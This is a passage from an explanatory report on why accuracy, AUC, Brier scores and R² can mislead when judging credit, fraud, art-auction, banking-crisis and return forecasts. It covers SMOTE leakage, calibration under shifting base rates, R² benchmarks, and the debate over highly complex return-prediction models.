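| Precision | 98% | 7% |
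| Accuracy | 94% | 98% |
| Accuracy of never flagging a payment | 50% | 99.8% |

A bank that read only the balanced results would expect 2 false alarms in every 100 flags, but would get more than 90. The models in the paper showed the same pattern. They looked nearly ideal on the balanced set and still caught most of the frauds on the original set, but the paper warns that precision needs careful attention in practice.

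Another problem arises if the developer applies SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets. SMOTE may then use a real borrower who ends up in the test set to create a similar artificial borrower in the training set. This is a form of leakage, meaning that training uses information that would not be available for real forecasts. The model can classify the real borrower correctly by memorising the artificial one.

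Chang and colleagues probably balanced their data with SMOTE before splitting off the test set. They give the test set as 7,355 good and 7,473 bad customers in one place and 7,422 good and 7,406 bad in another. SMOTE would normally make the two groups exactly equal, whereas a random split of already balanced data leaves small differences like these. With a base rate of 1.3%, only about one in 75 of the bad customers would be real and the rest synthetic. The reported accuracy of 99.4% also doesn't match the error counts. The best model classified 278 bad customers as good and 37 good customers as bad, which would give an accuracy of 97.9% on 14,828 customers.

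Experiments show that this leakage can inflate scores. In *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a classifier's accuracy rose as a larger share of the test cases went into the SMOTE step. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) uses data on telephone customers who cancel their contracts to compare SMOTE with class weighting, which makes each mistake on a rare case count more during training. Applying SMOTE before the split inflated the scores, but class weighting before the split didn't, presumably because it adds no artificial customers. In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), researchers deliberately added this flaw to a simple neural network for card fraud and expected it to outperform many published methods.

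According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of the method's history, researchers found in 2021 that more than 20 studies had near-perfect scores for predicting premature births, but the scores collapsed when the data were split before oversampling. Of the 71 papers in the survey that propose new versions of SMOTE, 34 state that resampling stayed within the training data, 36 don't specify, and one reports numbers that imply it didn't.

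Hossan and colleagues appear to have correctly applied SMOTE only to the training data. The larger class had 15,220 applications, and each class had 12,237 after SMOTE. The difference, 2,983, is the number of applications from the larger class in the test set.

Baisholan, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, looked for studies that kept the true proportion of fraud in both training and testing. From 1,425 search results, they removed 758 duplicates and irrelevant results and four more for technical reasons. They then assessed 663 papers in full and kept 44. They excluded the other 619 because the studies used resampling, didn't confirm that the original proportion was kept, reported too few measures or used unclear data. They don't give the number for each reason, so the review doesn't show how many studies distorted the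 proportion.

Of these 44 studies, 39 report accuracy, though usually for completeness rather than as a basis for decisions. Thirty-two use the same European data set, in which about 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that never flagged a payment would be 99.8% accurate.

### AUC or precision and recall

Moving the threshold of a risk score changes both recall and the false-alarm rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the AUC. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A random score has an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve, but its area under the precision-recall curve is about equal to the base rate, which is 0.02 if 2% of loans default.

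Researchers disagree about which curve is better for rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can deceive readers, who misunderstand what it means for a model to leave most of the good cases unflagged. In the 2% year, a model that leaves 95% of the good loans unflagged still raises 490 wrong flags for 140 right ones. Baisholan and colleagues also want the precision-recall curve to be the main measure for fraud. Of the 44 studies they reviewed, five report the area under that curve and 21 report the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

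In the European fraud data, a model with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the payments it flags. If the scores of frauds and legitimate payments follow two bell curves of the same width and the AUC is 0.95, a model that catches 70% of frauds also flags 3.6% of legitimate payments, and only about 3% of its flags are right. Cutting that false-alarm rate by nine tenths would raise precision to about 25% and greatly reduce the work of the people who check the flags. Yet if the improvement affected only the highest-scoring 70% of frauds, it would add at most 0.025 to the AUC.

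Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that it is a misinterpretation to call the ROC curve unsuitable for imbalanced data. They see it as an advantage that the curve doesn't change with the proportion of rare cases. If the precision-recall area is 0.3 in one country and 0.5 in another, the difference might only reflect a higher default rate in the second.

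*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also finds that the area under the precision-recall curve can unfairly favour improvements for groups in which the event is more common. If 10% of borrowers in one region default and 1% in another, a lender that uses this area to choose a model may get one that works well in the first region at the expense of the second.

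Those who prefer the ROC curve and those who prefer the precision-recall curve agree about the arithmetic. A fraud team will use one threshold, so more than the area under either curve, it needs the precision and recall at that threshold, calculated with the base rate of its own payments. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is better for comparing a model's ranking across years or countries where the base rate differs.

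### Probabilities of default

A lender needs accurate default probabilities to set interest rates and estimate its losses, but neither the AUC nor the accuracy ratio measures whether these probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if, among the loans it gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% default.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a set of probabilities, with each outcome recorded as 1 if the loan defaults and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 before averaging if the loan defaults, and 0.01 if it doesn't.

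The Brier score is small whenever the event is rare. If 2% of loans default, forecasting 2% for every loan gives a score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which looks almost perfect but contains no information about individual borrowers. The Brier skill score allows for this:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of always forecasting the base rate

The skill score is the R² formula from the start of the report, applied to outcomes of 0 and 1. In the 2% year, 22.2% of flagged loans and 0.64% of the others default. If the lender uses those two rates as its forecasts, the Brier score is 0.0169 and the skill score is 14%. If it instead forecasts a 100% chance of default for flagged loans and 0% for the others, the Brier score is 0.055, the same as the share of mistakes, and the skill score is −181%.

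Now the lender uses the same two probabilities in the 6% year.

| | Forecast | Defaults in the 2% year | Defaults in the 6% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged loans | 22.2% | 22.2% | 47.2% |
| Other loans | 0.64% | 0.64% | 1.98% |

The model ranks the loans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.825, but its probabilities are far too low. They add up to about 256 defaults, but 600 occur. If each default costs $400,000, the lender expects to lose $102 million but loses $240 million.

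The skill score rises from 14% to 19% because the flags separate a larger number of defaults from the good loans. With correct probabilities, the score would have been 29%. A lender that saw only the AUC and the skill score would conclude that the model had held up well or even improved.

A reliability diagram would show the problem. It groups the loans by forecast and plots each group's default rate against its average forecast. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. In the 2% year they do, and in the 6% year both are well above it. When events are rare, each point needs to represent many loans, because a group of 100 loans with a true default rate of 2% will have no defaults about one time in eight.

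If only the base rate has changed, the lender can correct each forecast by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new odds of default to the old, which is (6/94)/(2/98), or 3.13. The forecast of 22.2% then becomes 47.2%, and 0.64% becomes 1.98%. But the lender doesn't know the new base rate until the defaults have happened, which may take a year, so it has to forecast the base rate too.

The same correction applies to models trained on rebalanced data. If half of the training loans defaulted but only 2% of real loans do, a forecast of 80% should be corrected to about 7.5%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* lists damage to calibration among SMOTE's documented harms.

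### Unsold paintings

Bad outcomes are less rare in art auctions. *Research on liquidity and valuation risk assessment of art financial assets* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether a work will fail to sell, which matters to a bank that has accepted it as security for a loan. The study uses 96,314 lots offered at Sotheby's, Christie's and Phillips between 2000 and 2023, of which 27.8% went unsold. Its neural network combines a picture of each work with data on the artist, the price estimate, the auction house and the economy.

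The test is stricter than in most of the credit studies above. The researchers trained the model on auctions up to 2018, chose its settings on 2019–2020, and tested it on 17,609 lots from 2021–2023. In the test period, 28.2% of lots went unsold, close to the 27.5% in the training period. The AUC was 0.891, or 0.849 without the pictures.

The accuracy is 85.2%, compared with 71.8% for always predicting a sale. A logistic regression on the same lots had an accuracy of 71.6%, slightly worse than always predicting a sale, but it ranked the lots fairly well, with an AUC of 0.758.

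It is unclear how many unsold lots Jiang and colleagues' model finds. They report a precision of 0.823 and a recall of 0.801, with unsold lots as the event to be predicted. These figures imply about 20 misses and 17 wrong flags for every 100 unsold lots. With 28.2% of lots unsold, the accuracy should then be 89.5%, but the reported accuracy is 85.2%. The numbers would fit if precision and recall were averages over sold and unsold lots, in which case the model finds only about 68% of the unsold ones, but that explanation doesn't work for the other models in the same table.

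During training, Jiang and colleagues gave each unsold lot 2.6 times the weight of a sold one, so that the two groups counted equally. This should raise the forecast probabilities of going unsold, as rebalancing does. If a lot's true chance of going unsold were 28%, its forecast would be about 50%, and a forecast of 80% would mean a true chance of about 61%. A bank that used the raw forecasts to decide how much to lend, as the paper suggests, would lend too little unless it corrected them.

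The AUC fell from 0.902 in normal markets to 0.858 in volatile ones. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which here is the share of lots that went unsold, so the model must have become worse at ranking the lots.

The 27.8% figure may be too low for the art market as a whole. Jiang and colleagues dropped more than half of the original 214,806 lots, many for lack of a usable picture. They believe that poorly documented works more often fail to sell, and they warn that published results sometimes leave out lots withdrawn from a sale.

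### Warnings of banking crises

Central banks and economists use early-warning models to estimate how likely a country is to have a banking crisis in the next few years, typically from growth in credit and house prices. Accuracy is almost useless for judging these models, because crises are so rare that a model that never predicted one would still be right most of the time. Accuracy also counts a missed crisis and a false alarm as equal errors, although a missed crisis does much more harm.

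Suppose a model covers 25 countries for 10 years, or 1,000 country-quarters, and 40 of those come shortly before a crisis. The model gives a warning in 28 of the 40 and in 192 of the other 960. Its accuracy is 79.6%, while a model that never gave a warning would have an accuracy of 96%.

The usual alternative is a measure called usefulness, which asks how much better off a policymaker is with the model than without it. The policymaker first chooses a weight θ between 0 and 1 for missed crises:

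Loss = θ × share of crisis quarters missed + (1 − θ) × share of quiet quarters with a false alarm

Usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss

The term min(θ, 1 − θ) is the loss of a policymaker who has no model and must choose between never acting, which misses every crisis, and always acting, which gives a false alarm in every quiet quarter. With θ = 0.5, the model's loss is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25, so its usefulness is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, half the maximum of 0.5.

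Because the formula uses shares and there are 24 times as many quiet quarters as crisis quarters, equal weights count one missed crisis quarter as much as 24 false alarms. Stating that ratio directly and measuring harm in false alarms is clearer. If a missed crisis quarter is as harmful as 20 false alarms, never acting does as much harm as 40 × 20 = 800 false alarms, always acting as much as 960, and using the model as much as 12 × 20 + 192 = 432. The model therefore reduces harm by 368, or 46%, compared with never acting.

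| Cost of a missed crisis quarter, in false alarms | Best policy without the model | Cost without the model | Cost with the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never act | 200 | 252 | −26% |
| 10 | Never act | 400 | 312 | 22% |
| 20 | Never act | 800 | 432 | 46% |
| 24 | Either | 960 | 480 | 50% |
| 50 | Always act | 960 | 792 | 18% |
| 100 | Always act | 960 | 1,392 | −45% |

A policymaker should ignore this model if they think a missed crisis costs only five times as much as a false alarm, or if they think it costs 100 times as much. The threshold could differ between these two cases, since a policymaker with the higher ratio would want many more warnings. For the 10,000 loans, with a cost ratio of 20 and a 2% default rate, the same calculation gives a saving of 58%, even though the model is less accurate than approving every loan.

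These figures are less certain for crises than for loans. The 40 crisis quarters might be the eight quarters before each of only five crises. Warnings in 28 of them could mean that the model gave warnings in every quarter before three crises and in half the quarters before a fourth. If it had given no warnings before one of those three, the saving at a cost ratio of 20 would have fallen from 46% to 26%.

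## R², its benchmark and the series being forecast

An R² without its benchmark is as hard to interpret as an accuracy percentage without the base rate, because the R² of the same forecasts changes with the benchmark.

Suppose a risk index stands at 19 and then rises to 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 over the next five months. The no-change forecast for those months is 19, 20, 22, 24 and 26. It is too low by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the squared errors add up to 17.

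| Version of R² | Squared error of the benchmark | R² of the no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Against the average of the five months, 24 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Against the average of earlier years, 15 | 445 | 0.96 |
| Against zero | 2,920 | 0.99 |
| Against the no-change forecast itself | 17 | 0 |
| Squared correlation of forecasts and outcomes | no benchmark | 0.99 |

A vendor could sell the no-change forecast with an R² of 0.99 and not be lying.

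Since 1 − R² is the model's summed squared error divided by the benchmark's, a reader who knows how the benchmarks compare can convert one R² into another:

new R² = 1 − (1 − old R²) × old benchmark's squared error / new benchmark's squared error

For the first two rows, this gives 1 − 0.425 × 40/445 = 0.96.

Changing the benchmark cannot reverse the R² ranking of two models that forecast the same cases, but it can make the gap between them look large or trivial. A model with a summed squared error of 10 has an R² of 0.75 when the benchmark is the five-month average, compared with 0.58 for the no-change forecast. When the benchmark is zero, the values are 0.997 and 0.994.

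### What squared correlation hides

Some software and many papers calculate R² as the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. This equals the textbook R² for a straight-line regression scored on its own training data, but usually not for forecasts of new data.

The no-change forecast lags the rising index by a month, so it is too low by 1.8 on average. That bias accounts for 16.2 of the 17 points of squared error but does not affect the correlation, which measures only how closely the points lie to a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. Doubling all five forecasts would leave the squared correlation at 0.99 but lower the R² against the five-month average to −52. Even forecasts that moved in exactly the wrong direction could have a squared correlation of 0.99, because squaring removes the minus sign.

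Squared correlation is never lower than the R² against the average of the test outcomes, because it is the R² the forecasts would have after the best straight-line correction, chosen with hindsight. It can show whether a model contains information that rescaling could recover, but it is a poor measure of the forecasts as they stand. A model that always forecasts half the true loss has a squared correlation of 1, and a bank that set its capital by that model would hold half of what it needs.

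### Who uses which benchmark

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, forecast the US stock market's excess return, or its return above that of Treasury bills. Their benchmark for each month is the average return up to the month before, which an investor could have known at the time. They compute this average from returns back to 1871, although many of their predictors start later. This favours the benchmark, but they point out that a real investor would have had the same long history.

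For a single share, the past average is a much worse forecast, and researchers often use zero instead. Suppose a share earns an excess return of 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. An average over 60 months has a standard error of 15%/√60, or 1.9%, almost twice the true average. Its expected squared error is 1.2% larger than that of a zero forecast. Always forecasting zero would therefore give an R² of about 1.2% against the past average, which is a good score for monthly returns. On US shares, switching the benchmark from zero to the past average adds about three percentage points to a monthly R².

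The trading firm Jane Street also used zero as its benchmark in a $120,000 forecasting contest, according to Minimize Regret's *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric*. The post defends using the average of the test outcomes, as scikit-learn's function does. Because that average includes future values, a positive score against it seems to be an achievement. On a series of monthly airline passengers, forecasting the average of the training years gives an R² of −8.24, because traffic had grown so much. Forecasting each month with the figure from a year earlier gives 0.54.

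The average of the test outcomes is a hard benchmark to beat only when the outcomes scatter around it. If they drift, as the risk index does, a forecast that repeats the last value easily beats the average.

*Electricity Market Predictability* (Cai, Li and Wang, 2025) reports R² against several benchmarks for forecasts of daily changes in Singapore's electricity price. One of the best models has an R² of 43.70% against either zero or the average, 36.85% against a benchmark based on the lagged price, and 27.66% against an AR(1), which predicts each value from the one before. The last figure is the most useful, because it measures how much the model improves on a forecast simple enough to make in a spreadsheet.

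Their figures also rank two models differently depending on the benchmark. One model has the higher R² when the benchmark is zero (43.70% against 43.66%) but the lower R² when it is the lagged price (36.85% against 37.87%). Changing the benchmark can't reverse the ranking if both models share it and are tested on the same cases, so Cai and colleagues must have averaged over periods or changed something else between the two calculations.

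*Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (Roshka, 2026), which forecasts investment ratios and economic indicators, has a similar problem. It reports that a new method adds 0.047 to R² measured against the test-period average and 0.067 measured against the training average. The test-period average has the smallest squared error of any constant forecast, so replacing it with the training average should enlarge the denominator of R² and shrink the gain. The reported gain is larger instead, so something besides the average must differ between the two calculations.

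### Levels and changes

R² depends even more on whether the model forecasts a price or its change. In Econbrowser's *On R-squared and economic prediction*, the economist James Hamilton predicts the S&P 500 share index from its value a month earlier, using data from 1953 to 2013, and gets an R² of 0.997. When he fits the same model to the monthly change in the index, the R² is close to zero.

The levels and changes regressions make the same forecasts and the same errors, typically about 25 points, but R² compares those errors with a different benchmark in each case. In December 2013 the index reached 1,808, while its average over the 60 years was 459. The square of that gap is about 1.8 million (the post mistakenly gives 182,000), and the square of a typical error is 625. Forecasting that the index in 2013 would be far from its average since 1953 raises the R² of the levels regression but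 not that of the changes regression.

The same thing happens without a strong trend. Hamilton also predicts the 10-year US government bond rate from its last three monthly values, and the rate ended the period not far from where it began. The R² is 0.992 for the level and 0.136 for the monthly change. The unexplained shares are therefore 0.008 and 0.864, which means the variance of the level was about 108 times that of the change.

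One commenter on the post objected that nothing is wrong with either R², since the two regressions describe different things. That is fair, and a treasurer who wants to know next month's interest rate roughly can use the first. Hamilton argues that nobody can judge a model by an R² that changes so much while the model stays the same.

A longer test period raises the R² of a level further. If a price follows a random walk, its variance within a test period of n days is on average about n/6 times the variance of one day's move. Using that average, the R² of the no-change forecast is 1 − 6/n:

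| Test period | R² of the no-change forecast |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.90 |
| 250 days | 0.976 |
| 1,000 days | 0.994 |

Ojo and Okafor's 98% for GTBank's share price is almost certainly a score of this type. Their figures imply a variance of about 52, so the LSTM's typical error was about 1 naira. A no-change forecast would also have scored 98% if the price usually moved by about 1 naira a day.

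Using levels creates a second problem, which Granger and Newbold called spurious regression in 1974. Two series that wander without returning to a fixed average often drift together for years by chance. If an analyst regresses one on the other, the R² can be high and the coefficient can look highly significant even though the series are unrelated. A bank could find such a relationship between its total loan losses and the population of a distant country.

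In a spurious regression, the errors usually keep the same sign for long stretches. The Durbin-Watson statistic is near 2 if successive errors are unrelated and near 0 if they come in long runs. Granger and Newbold's rule of thumb is to distrust a regression whose R² is larger than its Durbin-Watson statistic. The simplest remedy is to regress changes in the series on changes in the predictors and check whether the relationship remains.

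### How much of a return anyone can forecast

R² is very low when the target is a return. Hamilton explains why economists expect this. If investors knew this month that an index at 1,800 would reach 1,900 next month, they would buy immediately and push the price up this month.

Goyal and Welch tested the best-known predictors of the US stock market, including dividend yields and interest rates, against the historical average. Campbell and Thompson report that the average almost always forecast better. Goyal and Welch concluded that economists hadn't yet found a predictor with meaningful and reliable power.

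Campbell and Thompson replied that a sensible investor wouldn't follow a regression blindly. In the early 1930s, share prices were low relative to earnings, which ought to predict high returns. However, the regression had estimated a slope with the wrong sign from a short history, so it forecast a negative return. They set such slopes to zero, along with any negative forecasts. For predictors that compare share prices with company fundamentals, the monthly R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% without these restrictions and from −0.45% to 0.43% with them. When they took the slope and intercept from a simple theory instead of estimating them, the R² ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%.

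These gains were weakest from 1980 to 2005. Goyal and others found in a 2024 sequel that the predictors' out-of-sample performance had declined over time, as Cai and colleagues note in their review.

More flexible models have made little difference. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, published by the US Office of Financial Research in August 2026, applies about a dozen methods to the same cleaned data on shares, bonds, currencies, commodities, options and banks. Each method uses only the past values of the series it forecasts. Returns are nearly unforecastable for every family of methods, including neural networks. Machine learning methods do better on bank indicators and on basis spreads, which are gaps between prices that should be almost equal, such as those of a Treasury bond and a futures contract on it.

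This difference matters for risk forecasts because many of them predict slow-moving quantities rather than returns. An R² of 0.6 may be modest for a bank's cash holdings but would be implausibly high for next month's share return.

Rahimikia and colleagues tested foundation models, which developers train on huge collections of time series and then apply to new ones. One of them, Chronos, had an R² of −46.86% on the daily returns of US shares with five days of history, and −1.37% with 512 days. CatBoost, which combines decision trees, had R² values between −0.25% and −0.03%. CatBoost's forecasts had slightly larger squared errors than the benchmark's, even though they got the direction right slightly more than half the time.

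### The link between direction and R²

It seems odd that a model can predict direction better than a coin flip and still have a negative R². Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows how the two measures fit together. The benchmark is the no-change forecast, and the derivation has five steps:

1. Split each change into its sign and its size.
2. Assume that the model gets the sign right with probability p, whatever the size of the move. The expected change in the predicted direction is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, times the expected size.
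3. Write the size as σ|z|, where σ is the volatility known beforehand and z is a random shock unrelated to it. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a move of (2p − 1) × σ × E|z| in the predicted direction.
4. For such a forecast, the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, so R² equals the average squared forecast divided by the average squared change.
5. The volatility cancels, which leaves R² = κ(2p − 1)², where κ = (E|z|)²/E(z²).

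In practice p is the directional accuracy (DA), so the formula is R² = κ(2·DA − 1)². κ depends on how unequal the moves are. It would be 1 if all moves were the same size and about 0.64 if they followed a normal distribution, and it is lower when a few moves are much larger than the rest. Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index.

| Directional accuracy | R² if κ = 0.55 | Reduction in RMSE |
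|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.01% |
| 55% | 0.0055 | 0.3% |
| 60% | 0.022 | 1.1% |
| 74.3% | 0.13 | 6.7% |
| 100% | 0.55 | 33% |

At 55% accuracy, even the best possible forecasts reduce the RMSE by only 0.3%. Most models don't scale their forecasts perfectly, which can make R² negative. Suppose an index moves 1% every day, and a model gets the direction right on 55% of days. The best forecast is a move of 0.1% in the predicted direction, which has an R² of 0.01. If the model forecasts moves of 0.5% instead, its R² is −0.15. Any forecast above 0.2% scores worse than forecasting no change, even though the direction is right just as often.

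Zhang checked the formula by simulation, pairing artificial forecasts of known directional accuracy with real index returns. Most of the negative R²s came from forecasts whose scale hadn't been fitted to the data. Some well-scaled forecasts also had negative R²s because they happened to be right on quiet days and wrong on turbulent ones.

Luck has a large effect on an R² this small. For a perfectly scaled forecaster with 55% accuracy, one year of daily data gives an R² with a standard error of about 0.009, larger than the true value of 0.0055. That forecaster would have a negative R² in more than one year in four. Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier draft of their paper, notes that real predictors can also do badly for long periods even if the relationship is genuine and stable. *On Out-of-Sample Statistics for Time-Series* develops ways to estimate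 the variance of an out-of-sample R², using the returns of a Toronto share index as the example.

The formula also assumes that the model is equally reliable every day. Suppose instead that it is right 60% of the time on half the days. On the other half it guesses, and it forecasts smaller moves on those days. Its average accuracy is 55%, but its R² is 0.011, twice the figure in the table. Chen's results suggest that this can happen, since XGBoost was right more often on days when it forecast a large move.

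### Testing a claim of 74.3%

Dong and Xu's hybrid network had an RMSE of 2.12, compared with 3.12 for ARIMA, and a claimed directional accuracy of 74.3%. They don't report an R² or the score of a no-change forecast, but Zhang's formula can be used to estimate both.

With κ at 0.55, an accuracy of 74.3% corresponds to an R² of 0.13. The no-change forecast would then have an RMSE of 2.12/√0.87, or 2.27, and a lower one if the network's forecasts were less than optimal. ARIMA's error of 3.12 is at least 37% larger, so Dong and Xu's benchmark appears to be much worse than repeating the last price.

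This conclusion holds even if κ is 1, its highest possible value, and the network predicts the direction with certainty on 48.6% of days and guesses on the others, which also gives an average accuracy of 74.3%. The R² would then be 0.486 and the no-change RMSE at most 2.96, still below ARIMA's. The conclusion could be wrong only if the network was right mainly on the days with the largest moves.

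The improvement over ARIMA is also suspiciously large. The RMSE fell by 32% (34% in the abstract), about as much as a forecaster would improve on the no-change forecast by getting every direction right. This may be because the networks received each new price while ARIMA forecast many days ahead from a single starting point, but Dong and Xu don't describe how they ran ARIMA.

None of this disproves the 74.3% itself. An accuracy that high on daily prices would, however, be worth an extraordinary amount of money.

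### When a tiny R² is worth money

The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Campbell and Thompson show that R² should be compared with the square of this ratio. Consider an investor who cares about average return and variance and who adjusts the size of a holding to each forecast. If S is the market's Sharpe ratio and both numbers are small, then:

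proportional increase in average return ≈ R² / S²

In their data, the monthly Sharpe ratio of US shares is 0.108, so its square, S², is about 1.2%. A predictor based on ten years of company earnings had a monthly R² of 0.43%. Using it would raise the investor's average return by 0.43/1.2, or 36%. For an investor with moderate aversion to risk, the increase is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

Part of this gain compensates the investor for taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson therefore also calculate the annual fee that an investor who couldn't sell short or borrow heavily would pay for the forecasts. The fee is often about half a percentage point, before trading costs.

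Comparing R² with the squared Sharpe ratio, S², also gives an upper limit on plausible values of R². Campbell and Thompson warn that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe", because an investor who had one would already be rich. A larger R² is plausible over longer horizons, since S² also grows with the horizon. In their annual data, S² is 11.8% and the same predictor has an R² of 7.9%.

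*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasts from 13 predictors and reports a monthly R² of up to 5.41% for the US market between 1996 and 2019. By Campbell and Thompson's rule, an R² that high would multiply an unconstrained investor's average return by more than five. But it is the highest from several ways of splitting the sample, and the gains shrink when the data extend to December 2024, so the lower results are a better guide.

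The R² that Zhang's formula gives for daily forecasts can be converted to a Sharpe ratio. A trader who bets on the predicted direction every day, and bets less when volatility is high, has a daily Sharpe ratio of √(R²/(1 − R²)). Multiplying by the square root of 252 trading days gives the annual ratio. With 55% accuracy and a κ of 0.55, the annual ratio is about 1.2, three times the 0.37 that Campbell and Thompson give for the stock market. With 74.3% accuracy it is about 6, which few investors could match.

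Trading costs can cancel out a gain like this. If the index moves by 0.7% on an average day, a trader with 55% accuracy earns 0.1 × 0.7%, or 0.07% of the bet, per day, so trading costs of 0.07% a day would leave no profit.

In Rahimikia and colleagues' study, CatBoost's R² was slightly negative, but a portfolio that bought the shares with the highest forecasts and sold short those with the lowest earned 42% to 47% a year, with Sharpe ratios between 5.70 and 6.72. Such a portfolio uses only the ranking of the shares, so the forecasts' poor scaling doesn't matter, and a tiny advantage on each share adds up over thousands of them. These returns are before trading costs. With costs of 0.4%, every model in their cost comparison lost money, but at 0.2% some were still profitable.

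R² was also a poor guide to which model's portfolio would earn more. With 512 days of history, the original Chronos had an R² of −1.37% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.92. A version that the researchers adjusted to financial data had a similar R², −1.89%, but its portfolio earned almost nothing.

### The "virtue of complexity"

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) began a dispute that centres on how large an R² is believable. Statisticians traditionally avoid models with more parameters than observations, because such models can fit the training data perfectly and then fail on new data. Malamud and colleagues argue that in return prediction simple models fail, because they understate how predictable returns are. In an earlier version of the paper, they claim that R² and the Sharpe ratio both generally rise as the model grows.

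Their method works like this:

1. Take 15 ordinary predictors, such as interest rates, inflation and last month's return.
2. Multiply them by random weights, add them up, and take the sine and cosine of the sum. This produces two new predictors. Repeat until there are as many as 12,000.
3. Fit a regression on these new predictors using only the last 12 months of returns. A penalty keeps the coefficients small.
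4. Forecast the next month's return, and hold shares in proportion to the forecast.

*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses the same design with 600 random predictors, because using more than about 50 predictors per month of data brings no benefit in practice.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, attributes the profits to momentum, a bet that recent returns will continue. With far more predictors than months, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window. Months in which the predictors looked similar to today get more weight, and over such a short window these are usually the most recent months. The bet is smaller when the predictors have been volatile.

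The momentum strategy did well in the historical data. To test whether the model had learned it from that data, Nagel created artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. The model still bet on momentum and performed poorly.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, go further. They explain why R² can rise with complexity when there is nothing to find. Suppose the predictors contain no information, and let γ be the number of predictors divided by the number of months. If γ is above 1 and there is no penalty, the extra squared error caused by fitting noise is, under simplifying assumptions, 1/(γ − 1) times the variance of returns. Measured against the true average return, R² is then:

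| Predictors per month of data | R² with useless predictors |
|---|---|
| 2 | −100% |
| 11 | −10% |
| 51 | −2% |
| 1,000 | −0.1% |

The curve climbs steadily towards zero and never crosses it. A researcher who saw only the climb could take it for a virtue.

Guo and colleagues tested a model with 12,000 random predictors on US data from 1931 to 2020. They found an R² of about zero with the penalty that Malamud and colleagues preferred, and −0.01 without a penalty. The returns of the strategy based on the model had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy that used the average of the last 12 months as its forecast. Before 1975 that average was useful for timing the market. From 1975 to 2020 the complex model's strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market.

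Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with blocks taken from randomly chosen periods, which removes any connection with the returns being forecast. The model with the real predictors had a lower Sharpe ratio than about two thirds of the models with the randomly chosen blocks. They argue that the original design did well because it had no intercept and didn't centre the predictors, which let the historical average enter the forecasts indirectly.

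Their benchmark is weak. When returns are independent, forecasting with an average of 12 of them gives a squared error about 8% larger than forecasting with the true average. A model that only matches this benchmark could have an R² of around −8% against a long-run average, although the momentum before 1975 would narrow the gap. If anything, this strengthens their case.

According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud replied to Nagel in 2025 that strategies based on the volatility of the predictors describe their model better than momentum does. Guo and colleagues found that these strategies didn't earn significant returns either, once they allowed for the historical average. Their theory assumes that returns are independent of each other and equally volatile at all times, which they admit is unrealistic.

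Complexity may still help in markets that are easier to forecast. Cai and colleagues found that R² for electricity prices rose by about 1.5 points for each standard deviation of model complexity when the benchmark was zero or the average. But the increase was smaller and not statistically significant when the benchmark was the lagged price or the AR(1).

### R² as the standard measure

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman argued in 2021 that R² should be the standard measure for regression because it is more informative than RMSE, MAE or percentage errors. An RMSE of 0.07 could be good or bad, depending on the units and spread of the target. R² has a maximum of 1, which a model can approach only by predicting most of the variation in the target.

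Minimize Regret adds that the common complaint about R², that it rises with every added variable, applies to training data. On test data, a useless variable usually lowers R².

These are good reasons to prefer R² to an RMSE printed without any context. But R² gets its context from the spread of the target, which has nothing to do with the model. In the example at the start of the report, the lender lost between 10% and 70% on each of five loans, and forecasts with an RMSE of 0.071 had an R² of 0.875. If the five losses had been 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, the same errors would have given an R² of zero, even though the lender would have needed the same amount of money to cover them.

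A developer can also raise the spread by pooling different kinds of cases. Suppose half of a bank's defaulted loans are secured and lose 10% on average, while the other half are unsecured and lose 70%. Losses within each type have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that forecasts 10% for every secured loan and 70% for every unsecured loan has an R² of 0.90 on the pooled loans and zero within each type. A bank that already sets separate terms for secured and unsecured loans would learn nothing from the model.

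## R² when the risk itself cannot be observed

Nobody can observe volatility, so analysts have to compare a volatility forecast with a volatility proxy, an observable stand-in for the true figure. The R² then depends on the quality of the proxy as well as on the forecast and the benchmark.

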